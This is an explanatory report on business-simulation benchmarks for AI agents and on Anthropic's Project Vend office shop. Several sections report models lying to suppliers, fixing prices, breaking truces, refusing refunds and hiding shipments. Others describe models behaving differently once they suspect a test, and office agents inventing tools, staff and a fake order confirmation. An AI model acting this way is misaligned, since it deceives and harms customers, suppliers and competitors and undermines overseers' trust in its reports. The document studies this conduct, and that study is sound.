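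- Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.
- Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty.
- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

In the arena, it also priced its Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, justifying this as "premium positioning".

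The result surprised Andon Labs, so it reran the test with a different reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model writes out before acting. Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" than at "Max", the setting in the first test, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

The company's explanation is that Opus 4.8 reasoned so much that it lost more of its earlier context. A model's reasoning takes up space in the context window along with emails and sales lists. When the window fills up, the program compacts the history into a shorter version, which loses details. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High, and the program compacted its history more than twice as often. This could explain the duplicate notes, since an agent whose history no longer mentions its "BUSINESS_STATE" file may well start another one called "biz_state".

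Compaction can't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.8 at High wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 did at Max and still earned less. The comparison between High and Max is also hard to interpret, because lowering the effort changes how well the agent thinks as well as how much it remembers, and may reduce its bill. If reasoning counts towards the charge of $100 per million tokens, every extra ten million tokens would cost the agent $1,000. Running Opus 4.8 at Max with a larger context window and no token charge would show how much of the shortfall came from forgetting.

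Andon Labs subtitled its post "Better Alignment, Worse Performance" because it had found less misconduct in Opus 4.8 than in earlier models. Honest bargaining may have cost the model some money, but honesty doesn't require an agent to pay fraudsters or leave its machine empty. GPT-6 Astra later took first place without lying.

### The $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy would leave the shop with about $63,000 at the end of the year, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. The company calculated a profit of $206 a day from one product, assuming that the shop could buy it at half price. It allowed 60 days for learning the market and then counted 302 days of full profit, three fewer than the 305 left in the year. That makes $62,212, and the $500 starting cash brings the total to $62,712.

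The length of the learning period affects the result least. Each extra month of learning costs $6,180, so a shopkeeper who needed 120 days instead of 60 would still finish with about $50,000. Counting no profit for the first two months is also rather pessimistic, since the shopkeeper can sell things while learning.

The purchase price matters more. If half price means half of what customers pay, the shop takes in $412 a day and spends $206 of it on stock. If it paid 40% more for the stock, as Fable 5.2 did, its profit would fall to about $124 a day and its final balance to less than $38,000. A good negotiator may well be able to halve a supplier's price, since Opus 4.7 paid far less than Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937, so bargaining that well is not nearly enough on its own.

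The assumption of a single product is the weakest, since demand in the first Vending-Bench varied with the season and rewarded variety. A shop with one product also has the most to lose if its supplier closes, which can happen in the new version. But other products could add to the $206, so the figure might be too high or too low.

Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 figure from its own assumptions. No person has earned that much in the simulation, and nobody has shown what a competent one would earn. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, nevertheless treats the figure as a human result when it concludes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person would. Gemini 4 Carbon makes about $44 a day, and if the best score kept rising by $822 a month, it would reach $63,000 in 2031. Until people have played the same year, those figures only compare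 models with Andon Labs' estimate.

### A software company

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) argue in *CEO-BENCH* that running a vending machine involves too few decisions in too stable a world. They also object that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so an agent can win concessions with promises that no real supplier would accept. Their simulation, published that June, uses explicit rules for almost everything.

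The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash left after 500 days. The agent works by writing programs that can use 34 tools and search a company database of 19 tables. Each simulated customer belongs to one of 26 groups and has a hidden budget and a minimum quality for any given price. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for the price, and cancel if no plan is good enough when the next bill is due.

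Spending on quality, advertising, support and computing capacity brings in revenue only weeks later, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are, so it has to work this out from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network. At the start of every week, the program clears the agent's history, leaving only its instructions and a memory file it can edit.

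Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Thirteen finished even that run with less than the $1 million they started with, and four of those went bankrupt every time. The other three made money:

| Agent | Cash after 500 days (best run) | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
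| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |

Ranking models by their best run makes erratic ones look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt at around day 190, so its average across its three runs is about $3.8 million. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best completed run but ended it with $33,260.

Of the three successful companies, only Fable 5's kept customers until the final week. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early but had no customers by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's customer numbers dwindled to zero by day 420. A score based on final cash can reward an agent for winding the company down, as it can for selling off the last cans of cola below cost.

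The program at the top of the table keeps its prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed. It concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It had an unfair advantage, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of these rules in the simulator and reported the best one, while each agent had to learn the market as it ran the company. Still, its success raises doubts about the simulator as a test of how well agents adapt to a changing world, since the program made more money than any agent while barely adapting.

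Chen and colleagues put the most that anyone could earn at very roughly $2.2 billion. They added up what all 26 customer groups could pay, subtracted costs and allowed for friction. The fixed rules earned less than 1% of that total. As with Andon Labs' $63,000, no agent or person has come near the figure, so there is room to improve, but it is unclear how much of that improvement is achievable.

According to the logs, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, two of the better agents, put more of their advertising money into the most effective channel for each customer group than random choice would have. Three of the weakest models did worse than chance. The two Claude models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead far more accurately. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt fastest.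 These comparisons cover only a few models, so they don't prove what made the successful runs succeed.

### Two online shops

*MerchantBench*, published in July 2026, includes a human comparison, which Vending-Bench 2 lacks. The agent runs an online shop for 365 days with 26 tools and a catalogue drawn from 98,843 real product records. The agent finds out about supplier problems quickly, but the effects on customers show up later as refunds, bad reviews and penalties. To do well, it has to track individual orders and reconsider decisions it made weeks earlier.

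*MerchantBench* tested eight models with two sets of scaffolding in 48 runs. The best combination of model and scaffolding finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. By coincidence, Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of Andon Labs' $63,000. The *MerchantBench* figure is much better evidence of a gap between agents and people, because people actually ran its shop.

The agents failed in several ways that did not end the run. Some gradually stopped acting. Others kept working but attended to fewer and fewer parts of the shop, or did nothing about refunds and reviews when they finally came in. An agent can therefore stay in business for all 365 days without pursuing any year-long goal.

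*E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026) simulates another year of online retail, with 18 models and five runs each. It addresses the complaint about gullible suppliers by using fixed rules to decide every price and concession, with a language model only putting the decisions into words. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about 14 times its starting stake, even though it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two of GPT-5.5's shops failed as early as day 17, before any revenue had reached their accounts.

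### Do the simulations agree?

Only a few models have published scores on both Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench, and the two tests rank them differently.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 (average) | CEO-Bench (best of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $70,620 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11,313,982 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,327 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,260 |

Without Opus 4.7, the two benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. The other Claude models add to the disagreement. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 with the vending machine, but its best software company finished with 34 times as much cash. Fable 5 came first on CEO-Bench but was missing from the Vending-Bench 2 top ten in September, although Andon Labs had tested it in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

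Differences in memory may explain part of this reversal. In CEO-Bench, every agent loses its history once a week, however much it has written, so a model that reasons at length is no worse off than the others. That would remove the handicap that Andon Labs suspects in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may also simply be better at programming and data analysis, which CEO-Bench rewards and running a vending machine hardly requires. With three runs per model, the reversal could also be due to luck.

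The simulations' findings are more consistent on how agents fail. In all of them except E-Commerce Bench, whose published comparison mainly covers earnings and fraud, the researchers link poor results to agents doing less over time. Andon Labs sees steady tool use in its best models, and *MerchantBench* describes agents that gradually stop acting. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting costs and waiting, while Fable 5 was still changing its plans near the end.

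The program that runs a model can produce the same passivity, so some of a model's apparent loss of interest in its business may come from that program. Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools, instead of in their own simple program. Both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, which are meant for software engineering, caused the change.

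Skill at bargaining and avoiding fraud affects results less consistently. It explains much of the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the vending business, but GPT-5.6 Sol ran the most profitable shop in E-Commerce Bench despite being among the worst at avoiding fraud. CEO-Bench and *MerchantBench* put more weight on delayed consequences. The vending business tests these only lightly because its sales figures arrive every morning.

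Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-Bench to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. No model finished with more cash than it started with, which suggests that the agents have problems besides staying coherent for the full 500 days. But revenue in this simulation comes weeks after the spending that produces it, so 50 days may be too short for almost any company to turn a profit. A score for the fixed rules over the same 50 days would help show whether a profit was possible.

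## Price-fixing and deception in the simulated market

An agent's final balance doesn't show how it made the money. Andon Labs also reads its agents' reasoning, notes and emails, and since February 2026 it has found several of the highest earners lying to suppliers, withholding refunds and agreeing on prices with competitors. The price agreements occurred in Vending-Bench Arena and similar simulations with several competing agents.

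### Competing machines at one location

Andon Labs lets agents at the same location in the arena trade and work together, but scores each on its own bank balance. They can email each other and transfer money, as the Japanese site TechFeed explains, and they know their competitors are AIs. Every agent has a human name, so the others can't tell whether "Owen" is a Claude or a GPT model.

Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent difference can decide who makes the sale. Agents can complain to the management about each other. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every complaint in the July 2026 games received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened.

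In one of those games, all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Reece (2026) quotes this from a TechCrunch article. To see why the proposal was attractive, suppose there are only two sellers and 20 customers a day, who all buy from the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices are the same.

| Prices | Seller A's daily profit | Seller B's daily profit |
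|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Both charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| A charges $2.14, B charges $2.15 | $12.80 | $0 |

Without an agreement, either seller can win all the customers by charging a cent less than the other, so the price falls towards cost. If they agree to charge $2.15 instead of $1.60, each seller earns $5.50 more a day, all of it from customers paying an extra 55 cents per bottle. The higher price would put some customers off, but even if a quarter stopped buying, each seller would still make about $4.88 a day.

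Seller A can nearly double its profit by breaking the agreement and dropping its price to $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol did this after its competitors had accepted the $2.15 minimum.

Whether the trick pays in the long run depends on how B responds. If both sellers go back to $1.60 the next day, A has gained $6.30 once but now loses $5.50 a day compared with keeping its word, so it is worse off by the second day of the price war. But if A can talk B into a new truce straight away, it can cheat again. Near the end of the simulated year, B also has little time left to retaliate, so promises are least reliable then.

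### What Andon Labs found, from February to September

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to draw attention for price-fixing and deception. In the arena, it recruited all three competitors, including another Claude model, into a price agreement, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models. It also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and the supplier cut its price by 40%. In fact, the model was also buying from others, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

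Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and decided not to send the money. In its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies.

Andon Labs then found similar conduct in two more Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. One agent used its control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8, tested in May, still fixed prices but did so less often, and Andon Labs found none of the lying or power-seeking of the earlier models. In one game, Opus 4.8 accepted an agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It told itself that "tacit price coordination" was not against the rules, although the agreement was explicit and made by message. It often threatened competitors with a price war if they went below the agreed price.

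In June, Andon Labs ran five arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games are a small sample, Andon Labs ran another of its business simulations 24 times. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. This result is suggestive but not firm, because if the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples).

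Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. The number of emails doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share of messages about coordinating prices was more than twice as large for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". NeuronFeed reported another case in which the model refused a competitor's invitation in writing while privately planning to match the competitor's prices. The second case is less serious than it sounds, because a real shop can usually copy a rival's displayed prices legally if the two have no agreement.

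In the July games, Anthropic's Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later suggested dividing up the products or setting minimum prices, which would raise the same legal problem. Opus 5 held the record for running a machine alone, at $11,182, but finished second in the arena with about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol had about $7,400 and Kimi K3 about $3,200.

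By September the pattern had changed, and Andon Labs found no collusion when it tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in six solo runs per model and four arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three models lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

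Some of the lies were elaborate. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had agreed with its supplier by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its price history. It also claimed that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted months. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda. It was paying $1.35, and had asked for the $1.00 price but hadn't gotten it. The competing supplier matched the false price.

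GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and competitors, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The written policy is worrying because an agent with limited memory may follow it for months after forgetting the reasoning behind it.

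### How much the misconduct earned

Opus 5 had no competitors in the runs that produced its $11,182 result, so price-fixing cannot have contributed to it, but lying to suppliers and failing to pay refunds could have.

Refusing refunds probably saved the agents little. Over six arena games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Matching that amount would have cost Opus 5 about $108 a game, or 1.5% of its $7,000. Opus 4.6 estimated that refusing refunds saved it hundreds of dollars over the year, a larger share but still a small part of its $8,018.

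Lying to suppliers may have paid much better. One supplier cut the price of a soda by 35 cents to match a quote that Opus 5.5 had invented. On a can that sells for $2.15, this raises the profit by 44%, from 80 cents to $1.15. Opus 4.7 made up quotes and talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted without lying. But Opus 4.8 was also worse at many other parts of the job, so dishonesty may explain only some of that gap. A language model playing a supplier may also believe a false quote more easily than a wholesaler who knows the local market.

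The benefit of price agreements is the hardest to measure, because a successful agreement also raises competitors' profits. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five arena games and came last, but it could have earned less without them. To measure the benefit, Andon Labs would have to compare the agents' combined profits in games with and without agreements.

The table sets each model's conduct beside its average balance when running alone. A dash marks a gap in the comparison.

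| Model | Balance alone | Price agreements | Lies to suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | No | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | Yes | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six games | Yes | $8.54 in six games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes | Paid none |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | Yes | Refused most |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Yes | No | $655 in six games |
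| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No | Yes | Refused |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Some, but none in June | No | Paid all |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most of these models without telling a lie, so a high score does not require dishonesty. Similarly, GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the arena while dealing more honestly with customers and suppliers. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid every one and quoted only real prices to its suppliers, while Opus 4.7 paid none and made up quotes. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in some price cartels in that comparison before turning them all down in June.

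These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so comparing them can't show how much money lying earned. A better experiment would give one model the usual instructions in half of its runs and add a rule against false statements in the other half. If the balances were about the same, the lies earned little.

### The instruction to do whatever it takes

Andon Labs tells its agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance and says it will judge them on nothing else. One can object that the agents only did what they were told. People who bluff at poker are not dishonest, because bluffing is part of the game, and real buyers often exaggerate competing offers. On this view, the experiment measures how well a model plays a ruthless character on request.

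This argument has some merit, especially for the haggling. It is less convincing for an agent that keeps goods it never paid for or hides duplicate shipments, since few people would call either bargaining. A manager who tells an employee to do whatever it takes to raise sales has not asked for a crime. Most employees would understand the limits without a list, and a model's own standards should hold in the same way. Companies that use agents will write prompts about profit, and many won't think to prohibit price-fixing.

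The agents' results also suggest that the prompt doesn't explain everything. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 come from the same company and had the same goal, yet Opus 5 colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 repeatedly refused to. The models must have had different standards, or at least different ideas of what the instruction allowed. However, their opponents also differed, and Opus 5.5 never faced a persistent recruiter like Fable 5.

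TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. The site recommends that companies instruct their agents not to make false claims or coordinate prices, and that a person review refusals of refunds. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but a model that behaves well only when someone has listed the forbidden acts may still do harmful things that the list omits. Opus 5, for example, recognised one form of collusion as illegal and then moved to another.

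### When an agent recognises the simulation

Many of these models realised that the business was not real. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 did, and quotes the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin, who finds this unsurprising because current models understand well what they are and when they are being tested. Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse, reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

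An agent's lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat real people if it believes that nobody will suffer. Similarly, a person who robs a bank in a video game is unlikely to rob a real one. This supports the view that the agents were playing a game.

The same doubt applies to good behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishment the designers had programmed for collusion, and declined because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that gave ethical reasons for refusing. An agent that behaves well because it expects a penalty may behave differently in a real shop where it expects none. In a small example of this, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails because answering them cost money and used tokens, while ignoring them had no clear penalty.

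So when an agent recognises the simulation, its results, good or bad, are less informative about real shops, though not worthless. An agent that drops its standards whenever it thinks the world is fake may also drop them in a real shop, because agents sometimes misjudge which one they are in. Fable 5.2 kept suspecting tests during its simulated year and even doubted whether its trading partners were genuine, 新智元 reports. A model with that habit could easily mistake a real customer's complaint for part of a test.

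Fable 5 lied and colluded in the simulation, but it would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If its only reasoning had been that "none of this is real", it should have accepted the fraud too. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. Quiet price coordination is harder to spot than a false insurance claim. It could equally be that Fable 5's training included many examples of refusing fraud and few of refusing to coordinate prices. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the vending logs can't distinguish between them.

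Shevlin thinks chatbots in public use are less likely to scheme like this, because companies put models through final rounds of training to reinforce good behaviour. This is only partly reassuring, because Opus 4.6 was a finished commercial model and had presumably already been through those rounds.

### Use in safety assessments

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. The card for Opus 4.8 includes an explanation of why the model did worse on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7, according to a post on X that Backlist reproduces. The post lists poor robustness against adversarial agents as one of the model's weaknesses, which is consistent with the large sums Opus 4.8 sent to fraudulent wholesalers. This gives the simulation a second use in safety work, because an agent that is easy to cheat puts its owner at risk even if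 it never cheats anyone.

Opus 5 shows that a model can behave very differently in one setting than its general safety assessment suggests. TechFeed reports that in late July, Anthropic said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Within days, reports appeared that it had invented quotes and broken truces in the arena. Both findings can be true, because a model may deceive less often across a wide range of tests and still do so regularly in a market where deception is profitable. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers should care more about the arena behaviour.

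Anthropic (2026) also published a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, linked from the system card, and METR reviewed the report. Sabotage here means a model secretly working against the people it is supposed to serve, for example by corrupting their research. The vending results are only indirect evidence about this risk. Opus 4.6 deceived suppliers, customers and competitors in pursuit of the goal its operator had set, which does not show that it would work against the operator.

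The results undermine one possible argument for trusting Opus 4.6, that it is too honest to deceive anyone. Its awareness of the simulation is a separate problem for safety assessments, because a model that could tell its vending machine was not real might also recognise a test for sabotage. Passing that test would then be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

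## The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the vending business from simulation to a real shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and named the agent that ran the shop Claudius. Claudius lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month. By December, with newer models and better tools, it rarely had a week at a loss, though customers could still talk it into some very bad deals.

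### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The shop consisted of a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and change the prices on the iPad. Employees could ask it for products or report problems in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service.

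Andon Labs staff restocked the shop at the AI agent's request and also secretly acted as the wholesaler that received its orders.

The money was real, but Claudius did not control it directly. Backlund explains in *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that customers' payments appeared in a balance Andon Labs kept in its own database. Staff checked large purchases leniently, but would have stopped Claudius from spending, for example, $6,000 on a ten-inch titanium cube.

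In a later interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, the founders say they built the first version in about three days by taking the code of the simulated vending machine business and replacing the simulated parts. They expected Claudius to act like a buyer for a snack shop, comparing sales figures and trying out new products. Instead, most of its work came from customers, who could now write to it on Slack and asked for things no snack shop sells. One employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal that people buy as a novelty. Others followed, and Claudius was soon taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items".

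Lukas Petersson says the founders had wanted an entrepreneur that would get one request for a product and wait to see whether five other people wanted it too. Claudius ordered the product without waiting. It was quite good at filling requests. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also took up a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders for special items. Employees immediately started testing it with requests for sensitive goods and for instructions on making harmful substances, which it refused.

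### How Claudius lost money

Claudius caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value by buying a large number of metal cubes and then offering them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost.

Selling below cost is an easier mistake to make in a shop that takes special orders than in the simulation. In the simulation, an agent received a supplier's price, bought the goods and then decided what to charge. In the office, the customer asked for a price first and Claudius answered at once. If it quoted $60 for a cube that turned out to cost $80, it lost $20 on every sale.

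Discounts lost the shop money more slowly. Customers asked for them on Slack, and Claudius handed out codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If the shop bought a snack for $2 and normally sold it for $3, the discount would lower the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop would have to sell four times as many snacks to earn the same amount. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

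Claudius also missed chances to earn more. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

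Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This explains the discounts and hasty quotes well, since a customer who asks for a lower price is asking for a kind of help. It doesn't explain why Claudius passed up an $85 profit on Irn-Bru, when getting the drink would also have pleased the customer. It also doesn't explain why Claudius kept selling Coke Zero beside a free supply, which nobody had asked it to do. In those cases it seems to have lacked ordinary commercial sense, a separate weakness that may need a different fix.

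Forgetting may also explain why the discounts came back. Anthropic listed learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase and thought a proper system for tracking customers would help.

Customers could also deceive Claudius gradually. Backlund says it usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages, though it gave free chips to someone who claimed to have lost their food stamps. When a customer built up a false story over ten or more messages, Claudius always came to believe it. The simulated customers in Vending-Bench could not attempt this, since they only chose whether to buy.

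Despite the losses, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because most of the failures looked fixable with better tools, clearer instructions and smarter models. The second phase tested that forecast.

### The agent that took itself for a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another company to restock the shop. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius responded by trying to send a series of emails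 to Anthropic's security team.

Then the agent realised that it was April Fool's Day. In its notes, it recorded a meeting with security at which it learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. It gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it ended. Parts of the set-up were misleading. For example, Anthropic had told Claudius that it was using email when it was using Slack. The founders of Andon Labs say the confusion lasted more than 36 hours. They trace it to an exchange in which Claudius responded as if offended by Backlund's curt messages, from which it spread to the conversations Claudius was having with customers at the same time. Petersson guesses that the episode ended because the imaginary meeting notes happened to cancel out the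 effect of the text before them.

If so, Claudius recovered for worse reasons than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which corrected a false belief in the simulation by rereading a real email. Claudius replaced one false belief with another that happened to let it keep working. Andon Labs could test Petersson's guess by giving the same model the saved messages with and without the meeting notes and checking whether it still claims to be a person.

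### Seven machines by August

Andon Labs soon put machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report* (2025) counts seven at the end of August, at AI companies and related firms. They ran on six language models and had more than 500 users. Their total sales since installation had passed $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine and $28 per user. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

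In the worst example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including $50 of store credit. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. Another customer added a Tesla Cybertruck to an order, also for $1. The agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40 of revenue. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, it wrote to Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the happy hour orders.

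No money was lost in these cases, because a person still had to approve every final purchase. The same check stopped an agent from selling Apple MacBooks for $5 each to customers who had copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee. The agent was fooled because it could see only names. A reviewer also blocked an agent's email asking MIT to license language-processing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a budget of $1 million. The shops' accounts therefore leave out the agents' worst decisions, which might have caused large losses if the agents could have spent money without approval.

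The check did not stop every poor decision. Petersson describes an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each and got an error because it had only about $1,600. It then bought three, which left roughly $100 to run the business. Backlund says the models did not seem to understand that they could save money now and use it later.

The office agents also told customers things that weren't true. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When Backlund questioned it, it gave the program's name and a list of its inputs. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, invented a four-person pricing team and named each member. According to the founders, when another agent was asked to prove it had placed an order, it emailed itself a fake confirmation and forwarded it to them.

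These lies differ from the ones in the simulated arena, where agents misled suppliers to get lower prices. Andon Labs found that in nearly all the deception in its office machines, the agent made something up to please the person asking. Such lies usually earned the shop nothing, but they may be harder for an owner to spot because the customer is satisfied until the order fails to arrive.

Agents often made more sensible decisions for a while after staff or well-meaning customers reminded them to think about profit and check whether a plan was feasible. This suggests that the models had the knowledge to avoid many of their mistakes but did not use it unprompted. The second phase of Project Vend built some of these reminders into the shop.

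### New models, tools and colleagues

Anthropic reported on the second phase on 18 December 2025. Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping, and added no new defences against manipulation. Most of the changes to the scaffolding dealt with something that had gone wrong before:

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
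| Records of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | Claudius lost track of what it had agreed with whom |
| The purchase cost of each item, always visible | It sold goods for less than it had paid |
| A web browser for checking prices and delivery times | It quoted prices without research |
| Payment links | Customers could order without paying first |
| Reminders | It forgot tasks |
| A manager agent | It gave too many discounts and free items |

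Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so it had to buy stock through a person. Andon Labs also split the agent into several parallel branches that shared some memory but kept a separate history for each conversation. With a single agent, when ten customers wrote at once, their half-finished orders were mixed together in one history.

A second new agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. Its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo, and many of its products made a decent profit. The exception was a hat with the shop's name, "Vendings and Stuff", which sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not work out. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself. If the shop did not pay for that machine, its profit on the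 cubes is overstated.

The business also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Anthropic joked that a cynic might question expanding a business that could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Across all sites, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. This was an improvement on the first phase, but the combined figure could include a site that lost money, and a positive margin on goods might not cover the cost of the model or of the people who helped it.

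### Seymour Cash

Anthropic named the manager agent Seymour Cash and gave it a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel reserved for the two agents. Seymour's rules sounded strict, requiring its approval for all financial decisions and a margin of at least 50% on every item.

In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, noted that the shop had reached $2,649.20, and miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is a smaller problem than the choice of revenue rather than profit as the target.

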